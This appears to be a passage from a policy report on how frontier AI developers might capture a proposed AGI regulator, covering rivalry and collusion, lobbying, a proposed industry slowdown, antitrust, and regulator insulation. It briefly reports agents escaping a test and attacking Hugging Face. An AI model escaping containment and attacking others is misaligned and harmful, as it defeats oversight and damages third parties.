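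A bank's former leaders can also cite a lenient rating in their defense. *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's former finance chief told a court in June 2026 that regulators had consistently rated the bank satisfactory. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was suing the bank's former leaders for mismanagement. If an AI model caused a disaster, its developer could similarly cite the authority's approval, so the law should say how much protection, if any, that approval gives.

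## Whether rivalry among developers checks capture or eases it

The frontier developers compete fiercely for customers, staff and investors, so each has a reason to tell a regulator when another is misleading it. An AGI authority that could get developers to report on each other would need fewer experts of its own. But the developers also want some of the same things from government, and because there are only about five of them, they can easily ask for those things together.

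### How rivals can inform a regulator

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), worked out when a decision-maker can trust biased sources. They assume a company can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If every important fact would help at least one company that knows it, the decision-maker will learn the facts even without being very sophisticated. OpenAI might hide a test showing that a safeguard is cheap, but Anthropic would gladly publish a similar test if it already used the safeguard.

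This works only if the rival has the evidence. Anthropic can test any model that OpenAI sells, and its engineers can probably tell whether a safeguard that OpenAI calls impossible could be built. But they cannot see OpenAI's unreleased models or read its managers' emails. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave that attack as one of his two main reasons for slowing AI down, but he relied on an investigation that the non-profit METR had already published.

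In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole give a reason to use opposing parties even when a neutral investigator is available. An investigator who looks for evidence on both sides may find equally strong arguments for and against a decision, which leaves the decision the same as if she had found nothing. If her reward depends on changing the decision, she has little reason to look hard. Two advocates who are each rewarded for winning do not have this problem.

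An AGI authority could invite Google to argue against OpenAI's claim that a new model is safe. Google would exaggerate, and it would also want to see OpenAI's files for competitive reasons. The authority could show Google the claim and the test results without the details of how OpenAI built the model, and then repeat any test that Google said had gone wrong.

Comparing developers can help a regulator even if no developer accuses another. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) describes a regulator that sets each firm's price using the costs of similar firms but not the firm's own. A firm therefore keeps what it saves by cutting costs and cannot charge customers for its waste.

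Suppose an authority asks four developers how long a new safeguard would delay a release, and plans to give them that much time to install it.

| Developer | Weeks of delay it reports | Average of the other three | Median of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 10.7 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 6.3 | 6 |

D should have to explain why it reported 20 weeks when the truth was six. If the authority gave every developer the average of all four reports, D would benefit from its answer, which would raise the average from 6.25 weeks to 9.75. Leaving out each developer's own figure removes that benefit. The average of the others still gives A and B far too long because of D's answer, but one extreme answer hardly affects the median (the middle figure).

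If all four developers agree to say 20 weeks, the comparison is useless. Under the median rule, agreement among three is enough to make it useless. If only C and D said 20 and the others said six, C and D would each get six weeks and the two honest developers would get 20.

D may also be telling the truth. Its model might need retraining before the safeguard will work, while the other three can just add a filter. Shleifer's regulator can correct for differences it can measure, but four companies provide very little data to work out the corrections. The authority should treat an odd answer as a reason to ask questions and not as proof of a lie.

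Rivalry can also give a company more reason to hide problems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. A developer that would lose customers to a competitor during a delay has more to gain than a monopolist from suppressing a bad test result.

### Why a few rivals can act together

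Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones because each member gets a large enough share of the benefit to justify paying for it. Suppose that postponing a safety rule would be worth $1 billion to an industry and would take $50 million of lobbying. If the industry had five equal firms, each would gain $200 million and be willing to pay the whole bill, whereas if it had 1,000, each would gain $1 million and prefer to let others pay.

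Some evidence suggests that concentration and lobbying go together. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2023) note that a merger could in theory raise or lower firms' spending on influence. In American data from 1999 to 2017, mergers were associated with more lobbying. This does not prove that the mergers caused the increase, since an ambitious company might both buy its competitors and hire more lobbyists.

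Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* mentions a more worrying example, in which European carmakers worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A regulator comparing these companies would have seen several respected engineering firms all achieving roughly the legal minimum, and might well have concluded that nothing better was practical.

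Developers may share an interest without coordinating. All of them gain if a rule is delayed, courts limit their liability, or incident reports stay confidential. On these questions, Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails, because no company that knows an unfavorable fact would benefit from disclosing it.

Some of the companies also own stakes in their rivals. The blogger aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic. Google's parent company has also invested in Anthropic. If an investor owned 10% of a rival, exposing a flaw that wiped $50 billion off the rival's value would cost the investor $5 billion. It would have to weigh that loss against the gain from any customers it won.

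### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes this strategy. For example, a testing rule might cost the leading developer $100 million a year but drive out a smaller competitor whose customers would bring the leader $300 million a year in profit. The leader would gain $200 million a year from the rule, so it would have reason to lobby for it.

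In the same year, Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* described how such lobbying can find respectable allies. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could act in the bootleggers' interest and justify it with the Baptists' moral arguments.

AI safety rules could easily work this way, because many of their costs do not depend on a developer's size. Suppose a yearly audit costs $10 million. That is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, where the Illinois audit law starts to apply, but 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The usual solution is to exempt small companies, but a growing company then has to pay the full cost at about the time it starts to threaten the leaders.

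Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, examine how competition and political influence affect each other over time. In their model, two firms compete and a self-interested policymaker can set a minimum technology standard. She picks a level that only the leader can meet, which shuts the follower out of the market, and the leader pays her a share of the value of that protection. The standard also makes it easier for the leader to stay ahead, so a small early advantage can grow into a protected monopoly.

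However, the policymaker does not want the leader to get too far ahead. The leader pays her ρ × (M − D), where M is its profit as a monopolist, D is its profit if it has to compete, and ρ is her share. If M is 100, D is 60 and ρ is a quarter, protection is worth 40 to the leader, which pays the policymaker 10 and keeps 90.

If the leader improves until M is 110 and D is 98, protection is worth only 12 and the policymaker gets 3. She might then do better to drop the standard for a while. If this let the follower catch up enough to make protection worth 16 next year, she could collect 4 then. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 3.6 to her today, which is more than 3.

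The leader anticipates this, so it stops improving its technology just before it would lose protection. The result is a monopoly that hardly innovates. Callander and colleagues show that the technology never advances further than it would if the policymaker always protected the leader, and usually advances less. The follower is close enough to threaten the leader, but the threat mostly benefits the policymaker, who gets paid for holding the follower back.

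The model has only two firms and leaves out any public benefit from the standard. A standard that only one developer can meet might be right if the other's AI is dangerous, and people who want AI to advance more slowly might not mind the lack of innovation. But the model shows that a strong competitor close behind the leader does not always prevent capture. It also suggests a reason to insulate the people who set AI standards, since an official with a fixed salary and no campaign to finance has less use for the leader's money than an elected one.

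### State laws and political money

The developers have disagreed in public about state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The bill requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In August, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had asked the governor in a letter to treat a developer as complying if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

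The disagreement soon extended to elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta also set up its own political groups.

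The two groups' money does not cancel out, because $100 million is five times $20 million and a candidate who needs help against one group has to look for it from the other. Both groups' money comes largely from people with a stake in AI companies, and neither group has an obvious reason to spend on a question where their backers agree.

The end of the fight over the RAISE Act shows how quickly the developers' positions can converge. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the New York law when the governor signed it in December 2025, while calling for a national one. By then, New York had dropped the law's audit requirement. California's SB 813 gives developers even less to disagree about, since they don't have to use the auditors that the state approves.

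Anthropic has since asked for more than these laws require. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, and that a federal law should add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Anthropic would let the federal law override state laws on the safety matters it covers, but not on issues such as child safety. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how strict a national law should be, but both want it to replace at least some state rules.

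An AGI authority should pay attention to that point of agreement, because stricter states are one of the few checks on a weak national regulator. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed auditors, that month so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

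### The proposal to slow down together

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier developer. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other developers. Amodei said that pacing progress did not mean halting the training of new models.

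He argues for acting together on the grounds that competition makes AI more dangerous, since a company that stops to fix its model loses ground to one that does not. If he is right, an AGI authority cannot simply encourage as much rivalry as possible, because competition leads developers to rush as well as to expose each other.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported Dario Amodei, but neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right".

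Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since customers will never buy a dangerous product. He said that refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe is different from giving up on making better cars. His argument works best when the danger falls on the buyer. Hugging Face suffered from a test that another company was running, and refusing to buy OpenAI's products would not have protected it.

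David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to form a cartel. According to a column in Townhall, he said that insisting on their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". The columnist, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which does not make it more reliable. One good question in it is why Amodei asked for audits but not for stricter liability. An audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs Anthropic, whereas liability grows with the harm a company's products do.

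Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies both theories from 1983. In its account, Anthropic accepts a burden and asks the state to impose it on competitors, which raises their costs, and the Baptist and the bootlegger are the same person. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Anyone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also say this, since a slowdown that left out Meta might achieve very little.

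In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself, whatever Amodei's motives.

The charge that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out has two main replies. The first is that its proposals mostly spare them. Lawfare reports that Amodei repeatedly says rules should reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes thresholds in Anthropic's June framework that limit the duties to developers of the most capable models. The second is that the framework would rate and assign evaluators so that developers could not shop for a lenient one, which would be a strange request from a company trying to control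 its evaluators.

Anthropic wants to base those thresholds on what a model can do instead of on the computing power used to train it, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. This makes sense for safety, but it would eventually extend the rules to small companies with little money for compliance.

The other reply is that Amodei asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI and had no dominant position to protect. Pure self-interest is therefore a less convincing explanation, though a company that sells itself as the safe choice might benefit from safety rules even when it trails a competitor. When Anthropic called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance.

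Sacks has a stronger commercial argument about open models. In July 2026, while officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, against about $4 for comparable American ones. On one platform, Chinese models' share of weekly use had been above 30% since February, compared with an average of 11% the year before. A ban would be worth a lot to both companies. But the article attributes the pressure for restrictions to national security hawks, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require evidence that the developers had worked to bring the restrictions about.

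By the same definition, the pacing proposal was at most an attempt at capture when Amodei published it. It had not changed any regulation, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown. Rivals and officials attacked it within days. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The optimistic theories predict this kind of opposition, which came mostly from people who expected to lose from the plan.

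### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement.

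Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. By 7 October, Koenig (2026) had reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

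Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". New rules might keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with each other. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

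Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

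That reasoning would discourage companies from asking the government for permission, even though one would want an honest company to ask. The public statements also may not amount to an agreement on any particular limit. No court had ruled on these questions by late October, when the plaintiffs were still opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its case and take it to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

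Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by what they said, because competition economists look at whether output falls, not why. They could have announced joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful.

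Some cooperation among developers already carries relatively little antitrust risk. The American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that competitors could share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this policy does not settle whether competitors can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when aicentral wrote about the gap.

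An AGI authority could avoid much of the problem by deciding the pace itself. If it ordered every developer to wait for certain tests, no developer would need to agree on a delay with a competitor. But the authority would have to set the length of the delay from its own evidence, because adopting a figure that the developers had negotiated among themselves would give legal force to a private deal.

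### Which issues divide the developers

The authority can use the developers' commercial interests to predict when a rival's evidence will be useful.

| Issue | Developers' interests | Who is likely to speak up |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model already on sale is unsafe | Opposed | Its competitors |
| Restrictions on open models | Opposed | Companies that publish their models, and those that sell closed ones |
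| The size at which duties begin | Opposed between large and small companies | Companies near the threshold |
| Pace of development | Leaders may agree, but those behind may not | Meta and Cohere, in 2026 |
| Cost of a safeguard that all must install | Mostly shared | A company that already uses it |
| Liability, and secrecy about incidents | Shared | Hardly any developer |

For the last two rows, the authority should rely on whistleblowers, its own tests, and outsiders such as victims, insurers and academics, who have no reason to keep the developers' secrets.

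To keep the developers' reports independent, the regulator should put its questions to all of them on the same day, before they have met to discuss the subject, and ask for the engineering records behind each answer. A developer can easily give a false answer such as "20 weeks", but it would have to fake or hide many of those records to support it.

Identical answers should make the authority suspect collusion. If four developers estimated honestly and independently, and each was equally likely to give any of ten whole numbers of weeks, all four would give the same number only once in a thousand times. Different answers are weaker evidence of honesty, because developers who colluded carefully would vary their answers a little.

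Antitrust agencies often break up cartels by waiving penalties for the first member to confess. An AGI authority could do the same for developers that had coordinated false reports. If a joint lie was worth $50 million to each developer and carried a $200 million fine, a developer that thought a partner might confess would have a strong reason to confess first. This would not help if all the developers had exaggerated without discussing it, because none of them would have a conspiracy to confess.

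Developers will still need to talk to each other about some dangers, such as a new method of tricking their models into helping with a cyberattack. The authority should attend those meetings, keep minutes, and forbid discussion of release dates or of how developers will answer its questions. It should also invite smaller companies. Three leading developers might all find a proposed standard reasonable, while someone from Cohere would be much more likely to point out that only those three could meet it.

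## Deciding how far to insulate the regulator from elected officials

A developer that fails to persuade the AGI regulator can still appeal to the president or Congress. Insulation makes these appeals less useful, but it also makes it harder for elected officials to correct a regulator that has begun to favour the developers. How much insulation the regulator should have therefore depends on whether it or the politicians above it are more likely to give in to the industry.

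### Pressure that travels through politicians

American lawyers traditionally recognise an independent agency by three features. The president can dismiss its heads only for a good reason ("for cause"), several people lead it instead of one, and it does not have to submit its rules to the White House for cost-benefit review. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow points out that legislatures often create such agencies because they fear capture, but she argues that these features are not necessarily the best protection against it.

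Barkow is mainly concerned with the imbalance Stigler described between an organised industry and a scattered public. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010), a reply to her article, describes how such an industry can use Congress to weaken even a diligent agency. The industry can press legislators to cut the agency's funding. The agency may also avoid a controversial problem because a fight with powerful senators would distract it from other work.

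Companies can also lobby the president. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang had built a close relationship with the president. The decision may have been right, and Nvidia makes chips, not frontier models. But the Commerce Department approves these exports, and the main bill on frontier AI would put its new regulator in the same department.

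Barkow would add other protections to the traditional three. Gillian Metzger, reviewing Barkow's article for the online law journal Jotwell, lists guaranteed funding, expertise requirements, limits on later jobs, ties to other agencies and the states, and the power to gather and publish information. Several of these have little to do with politicians. A limit on later jobs, for example, makes the agency less likely to favour the industry of its own accord.

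Barkow compares two American consumer agencies to illustrate the difference. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on the traditional protections and, according to another review in Jotwell, has been notoriously ineffective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had just created, received several of the additional protections. The reviewer could only hope that it would do better, and even if it did, comparing two agencies with different jobs would provide only weak evidence.

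Bagley warns that an industry can capture even a well-designed agency, because good design does not reduce the industry's wish to capture it. He also doubts that Congress would repair a captured agency, since few voters would notice the repair and the industry would fight it. If he is right, the legislature that creates an AGI authority may not get a second chance to choose the authority's protections against capture.

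### A regulator without other friends

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued against independence in a 1952 article on the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. An agency needs political support to keep its powers. The commission first drew that support from farmers and other shippers, and from presidents who wanted to restrain the railways. As these supporters lost interest, it came to rely on the railways themselves, which praised it and defended its independence. Huntington thought the commission favoured the railways in return, including over competing trucks and barges, and he wanted to end its independence.

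Marver Bernstein turned this into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). In his account, a public campaign leads to a new commission, which regulates vigorously at first. The campaigners then move on to other causes, and the commission grows cautious until it mainly protects the industry. Bernstein thought independence sped up this decline because the commission could not count on the president to back it in a dispute.

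The railway case is less clear than Huntington's account suggests. In 1920 Congress told the commission to set rates that would give the railways a fair return, so the law required some of the commission's favorable treatment of them. An AGI authority might also have more lasting supporters, such as safety campaigners, worried employees of the developers, and companies that AI agents have attacked. A president's support is not reliable either, since the regulator can lose it at the next election.

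*Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg, 2020) treats captured politicians and captured regulators as examples of one problem, which Bagg calls state capture and which occurs whenever public power serves some faction at the public's expense. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, he does not require the faction to have intended this. He agrees with critics of bureaucracy that officials beyond popular oversight are dangerous, but he thinks a weak state is dangerous too, because it leaves powerful private groups free to extend their advantages.

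Bagg also argues that elections restrain leaders, because no party can be sure of keeping power, but do not give the public real control over policy. Most people know little about most political questions, and those with concentrated private power have an outsized influence on the political agenda and the news. An elected official's order to the regulator may therefore reflect the developers' wishes more than the voters'.

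Insulating the regulator would leave the developers as rich and well connected as before. Bagg argues that governments should also act directly against concentrated private power, which here might mean limiting how much of the AI industry one company can own. He does not want the state to take over the industry, because that would give the state's leaders great discretion and leave their opponents few ways to resist.

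### Issues that voters ignore

Politicians are more open to business on some issues than on others. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters were paying attention and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Business leaders had much less success on issues the public had noticed, such as executive pay.

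The US public is paying attention to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many communities oppose for local reasons. Hardly any of these voters will follow how a regulator decides whether a change to a model is large enough to require a new safety report. Culpepper's evidence suggests that developers would do best on decisions like that one.

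The same inattention affects the regulator. If nobody outside the industry is watching a decision, the regulator's staff will hear only from the developers, whether or not a politician can overrule the regulator.

### A model of the two routes

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let *a* be the chance that the authority, left alone, decides in the industry's favour. Let *q* be the chance that elected officials would do so, and *r* the chance that they override the authority and impose their own decision. The final decision then favours the industry with probability (1 − r)a + rq.

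Insulation reduces r, which gives the authority's judgment more weight and the politicians' judgment less. For a fixed a, insulation therefore helps only if q is greater than a. In the table, insulation cuts r from 0.6 to 0.1.

| Situation | Industry prevails without insulation | Industry prevails with insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians are tougher than the authority (a = 0.5, q = 0.3) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
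| Politicians are softer than the authority (a = 0.5, q = 0.7) | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Politicians are softer, but isolation raises a from 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The last row represents Huntington's worry that an insulated authority may turn to the industry for support. Insulation can then backfire even when the industry can influence politicians more easily than the authority. In this example, the benefit disappears if a rises above about 0.61.

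When a few developers hold most of the expertise, they are likely to have a lot of influence over the regulator from the start, because it depends on them for staff and information. Insulating the regulator from elected officials could increase that influence, because a regulator that dealt less with ministers and legislators would spend more of its time with developers.

The same concentration of expertise can raise q, because a senator who wants to know whether a safeguard is practical may well ask the same people as the authority would. If half of the politicians' judgment came from the authority's own advisers, a q of 0.3 would move halfway towards the authority's 0.5, to 0.4. Insulation would then raise the industry's chance from 0.44 to 0.49, which is half the increase in the table's top row. If all of their judgment came from those advisers, q would equal a and insulation would make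 no difference. The only remedy then would be expertise that does not come from the developers, which legislators need as much as the regulator does.

Legislators who create an authority also cannot know who will hold office in ten years. If tough governments (q = 0.3) alternated with soft ones (q = 0.7), an exposed authority's decisions would favour the industry 38% of the time under a tough government and 62% under a soft one. For an insulated authority, the figures would be 48% and 52%. The average is 50% in both cases, so insulation would make decisions steadier but no tougher overall. A legislature that feared a very lax government more than it valued a strict one might still think insulation worthwhile.

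The formula also assumes that politicians are equally likely to intervene whichever way the authority decides. On an issue that voters ignore, the developer may be the only one who asks them to intervene. The industry then wins if the authority favours it, or if the authority refuses and politicians reverse the refusal. The probability of this is a + (1 − a)rq. If a is 0.5 and q is only 0.3, cutting r from 0.6 to 0.1 now lowers the industry's chance from 0.59 to about 0.52. The case for insulation is therefore strongest for obscure decisions about a single company, provided something else stops the authority's own staff from favouring that company.

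### What each kind of insulation blocks

A legislature does not have to choose between a fully independent authority and an ordinary government department. It can decide on each protection separately.

| Protection | Pressure it blocks | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | Threats to dismiss an official who rules against a developer | Hopes of a job with a developer, and the choice of a friendlier successor |
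| Long terms that end in different years | A new president replacing every leader at once | Gradual replacement |
| Its own budget | Threats to cut funding | Influence of whoever pays |
| Freedom from White House review of rules | Lobbying of the White House reviewers | Lobbying of the authority |
| A right to publish without permission | Attempts by politicians to hide an awkward finding | Failure to look for awkward findings |

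On 29 June, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down the rule that members of the Federal Trade Commission can be removed only for cause. Their reasoning probably covers any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

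An American AGI authority with full powers would do everything the Court said a president must control, so Congress probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal. Without that protection, long terms do little to insulate them. The Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office in January 2025. One Democrat, the former chair, resigned as is customary, and Trump dismissed the other two in March. If he had needed to wait for terms to end, he would have had to fill three vacancies to be sure of appointing a majority himself, and only one of the five terms ends each year.

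The Court also doubted that removal protection makes an agency independent, saying that freedom from the president often leads only to "increased subservience to congressional direction". This matters when the president and Congress disagree, as they are likely to in 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, while the Democrats who take over Congress in January want to set guardrails. An authority that listened more to Congress would probably be tougher on developers for the next two years, but a later election could reverse this.

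Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before a commission can act. If four of five members had to approve a decision and only three could belong to the president's party, at least one member from outside that party would have to agree.

A president could respond by dismissing the members who objected and leaving their seats empty, so that the commission could not act. This would help the developers if they were free to release a model unless the commission stopped them. If they needed its approval first, they would have to wait, and would soon ask the president to fill the seats.

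A budget of its own would protect the authority from politicians and help it compete with developers on pay. But if that budget came from a levy split equally among five developers, the authority would lose a fifth of its income by shutting one down. The law could avoid this by fixing the levy's total and dividing it among the remaining developers.

Exempting the regulator from White House review is harder to judge, because it would also remove a check by outsiders whose work is not limited to AI. The value of that check depends largely on whether the president wants reviewers to look for costs to the developers or for favours to them.

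A right to publish lets the authority tell voters, journalists and rival legislators what it has found, without taking power away from elected officials. Publication could turn an issue that gets little attention into one that politicians have to worry about. Unlike removal protection, it should therefore help whether politicians are softer or tougher on developers than the authority is. Congress could also let the authority testify without first clearing its statements with the White House.

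Barkow's idea of sharing power with other regulators works best when each can act alone. Bagley describes a less promising arrangement, in which the federal pipeline safety agency concentrates on pipelines that cross state lines and relies on state regulators to check the rest. A captured state regulator could therefore undermine the federal agency. Two regulators with authority over the same developer would be harder to win over, because the developer would need both to be lenient.

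### Where the American proposals stand

The American proposals differ more in how much power they give a regulator than in how well they protect it.

| Proposal | Leadership | Money | How a model reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of AI (Sanders and Casar) | A cabinet-level head, presumably removable by the president | Presumably from Congress | The department must approve it |
| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | No funding authorised, and limited fees | The developer decides, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
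| AI Regulatory Commission (Sunstein) | Perhaps five members, independent if the courts allow it | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| National AI Charter Authority (Jayapal) | Unsettled | Charter fees | High-risk systems need federal approval |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes a cabinet-level agency advised by a board of outside experts. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* identifies the bill's two versions as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

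A cabinet department is about as exposed to the president as a regulator can be, and this one would have enormous power. The bill would pause advanced development until the department had written its rules, so a president who sided with the developers could appoint someone to write weak rules quickly, and one who opposed them could extend the pause by delaying the rules. But neither could lift the bill's ban on superintelligence without Congress, because the ban would be in the statute. When legislators are sure about a decision, writing it into law protects it better than any arrangement for the regulator's independence.

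The FRONTIER Act's regulator would be weaker and hardly better protected. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary for AI Security. The other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation, but this one would not. An earlier draft relied on the department's existing testing centre, with $100 million a year and the freedom to pay technical experts more than the normal government scale, but the bill introduced in July included neither the funding nor the pay flexibility.

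The choice of an existing department may reflect what the White House would accept. The White House had told Congress in its policy framework earlier in 2026 to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

The Under Secretary would write the rules, but only the Commerce Secretary could stop a dangerous model in an emergency. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger, and that no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. Congress would receive a copy of every order, but it would learn more about favouritism if the Secretary also had to report each warning that did not lead to an order.

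The bill text from the US House of Representatives also lets the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds for which developers and models the law covers. Allowing increases makes sense because computing gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies. But an Under Secretary who gave in to the industry could narrow the law's coverage, and a tougher successor might be unable to restore it.

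One useful protection in the bill is that state attorneys general who opt in could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A president therefore could not protect a developer just by telling federal officials not to enforce the rules. But the states would be enforcing federal rules, and they could do little if those rules were weak.

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would prefer a commission with a chair and perhaps five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He thinks there is a good argument for making it independent to reduce political pressure, but that Congress probably no longer has the power to do so. A president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention.

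In some cases, Sunstein's commission might also have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director. Metzger's review describes research on financial regulators showing that such duties can give a president considerable influence over formally independent agencies. A commission could therefore be less insulated than its legal form suggests.

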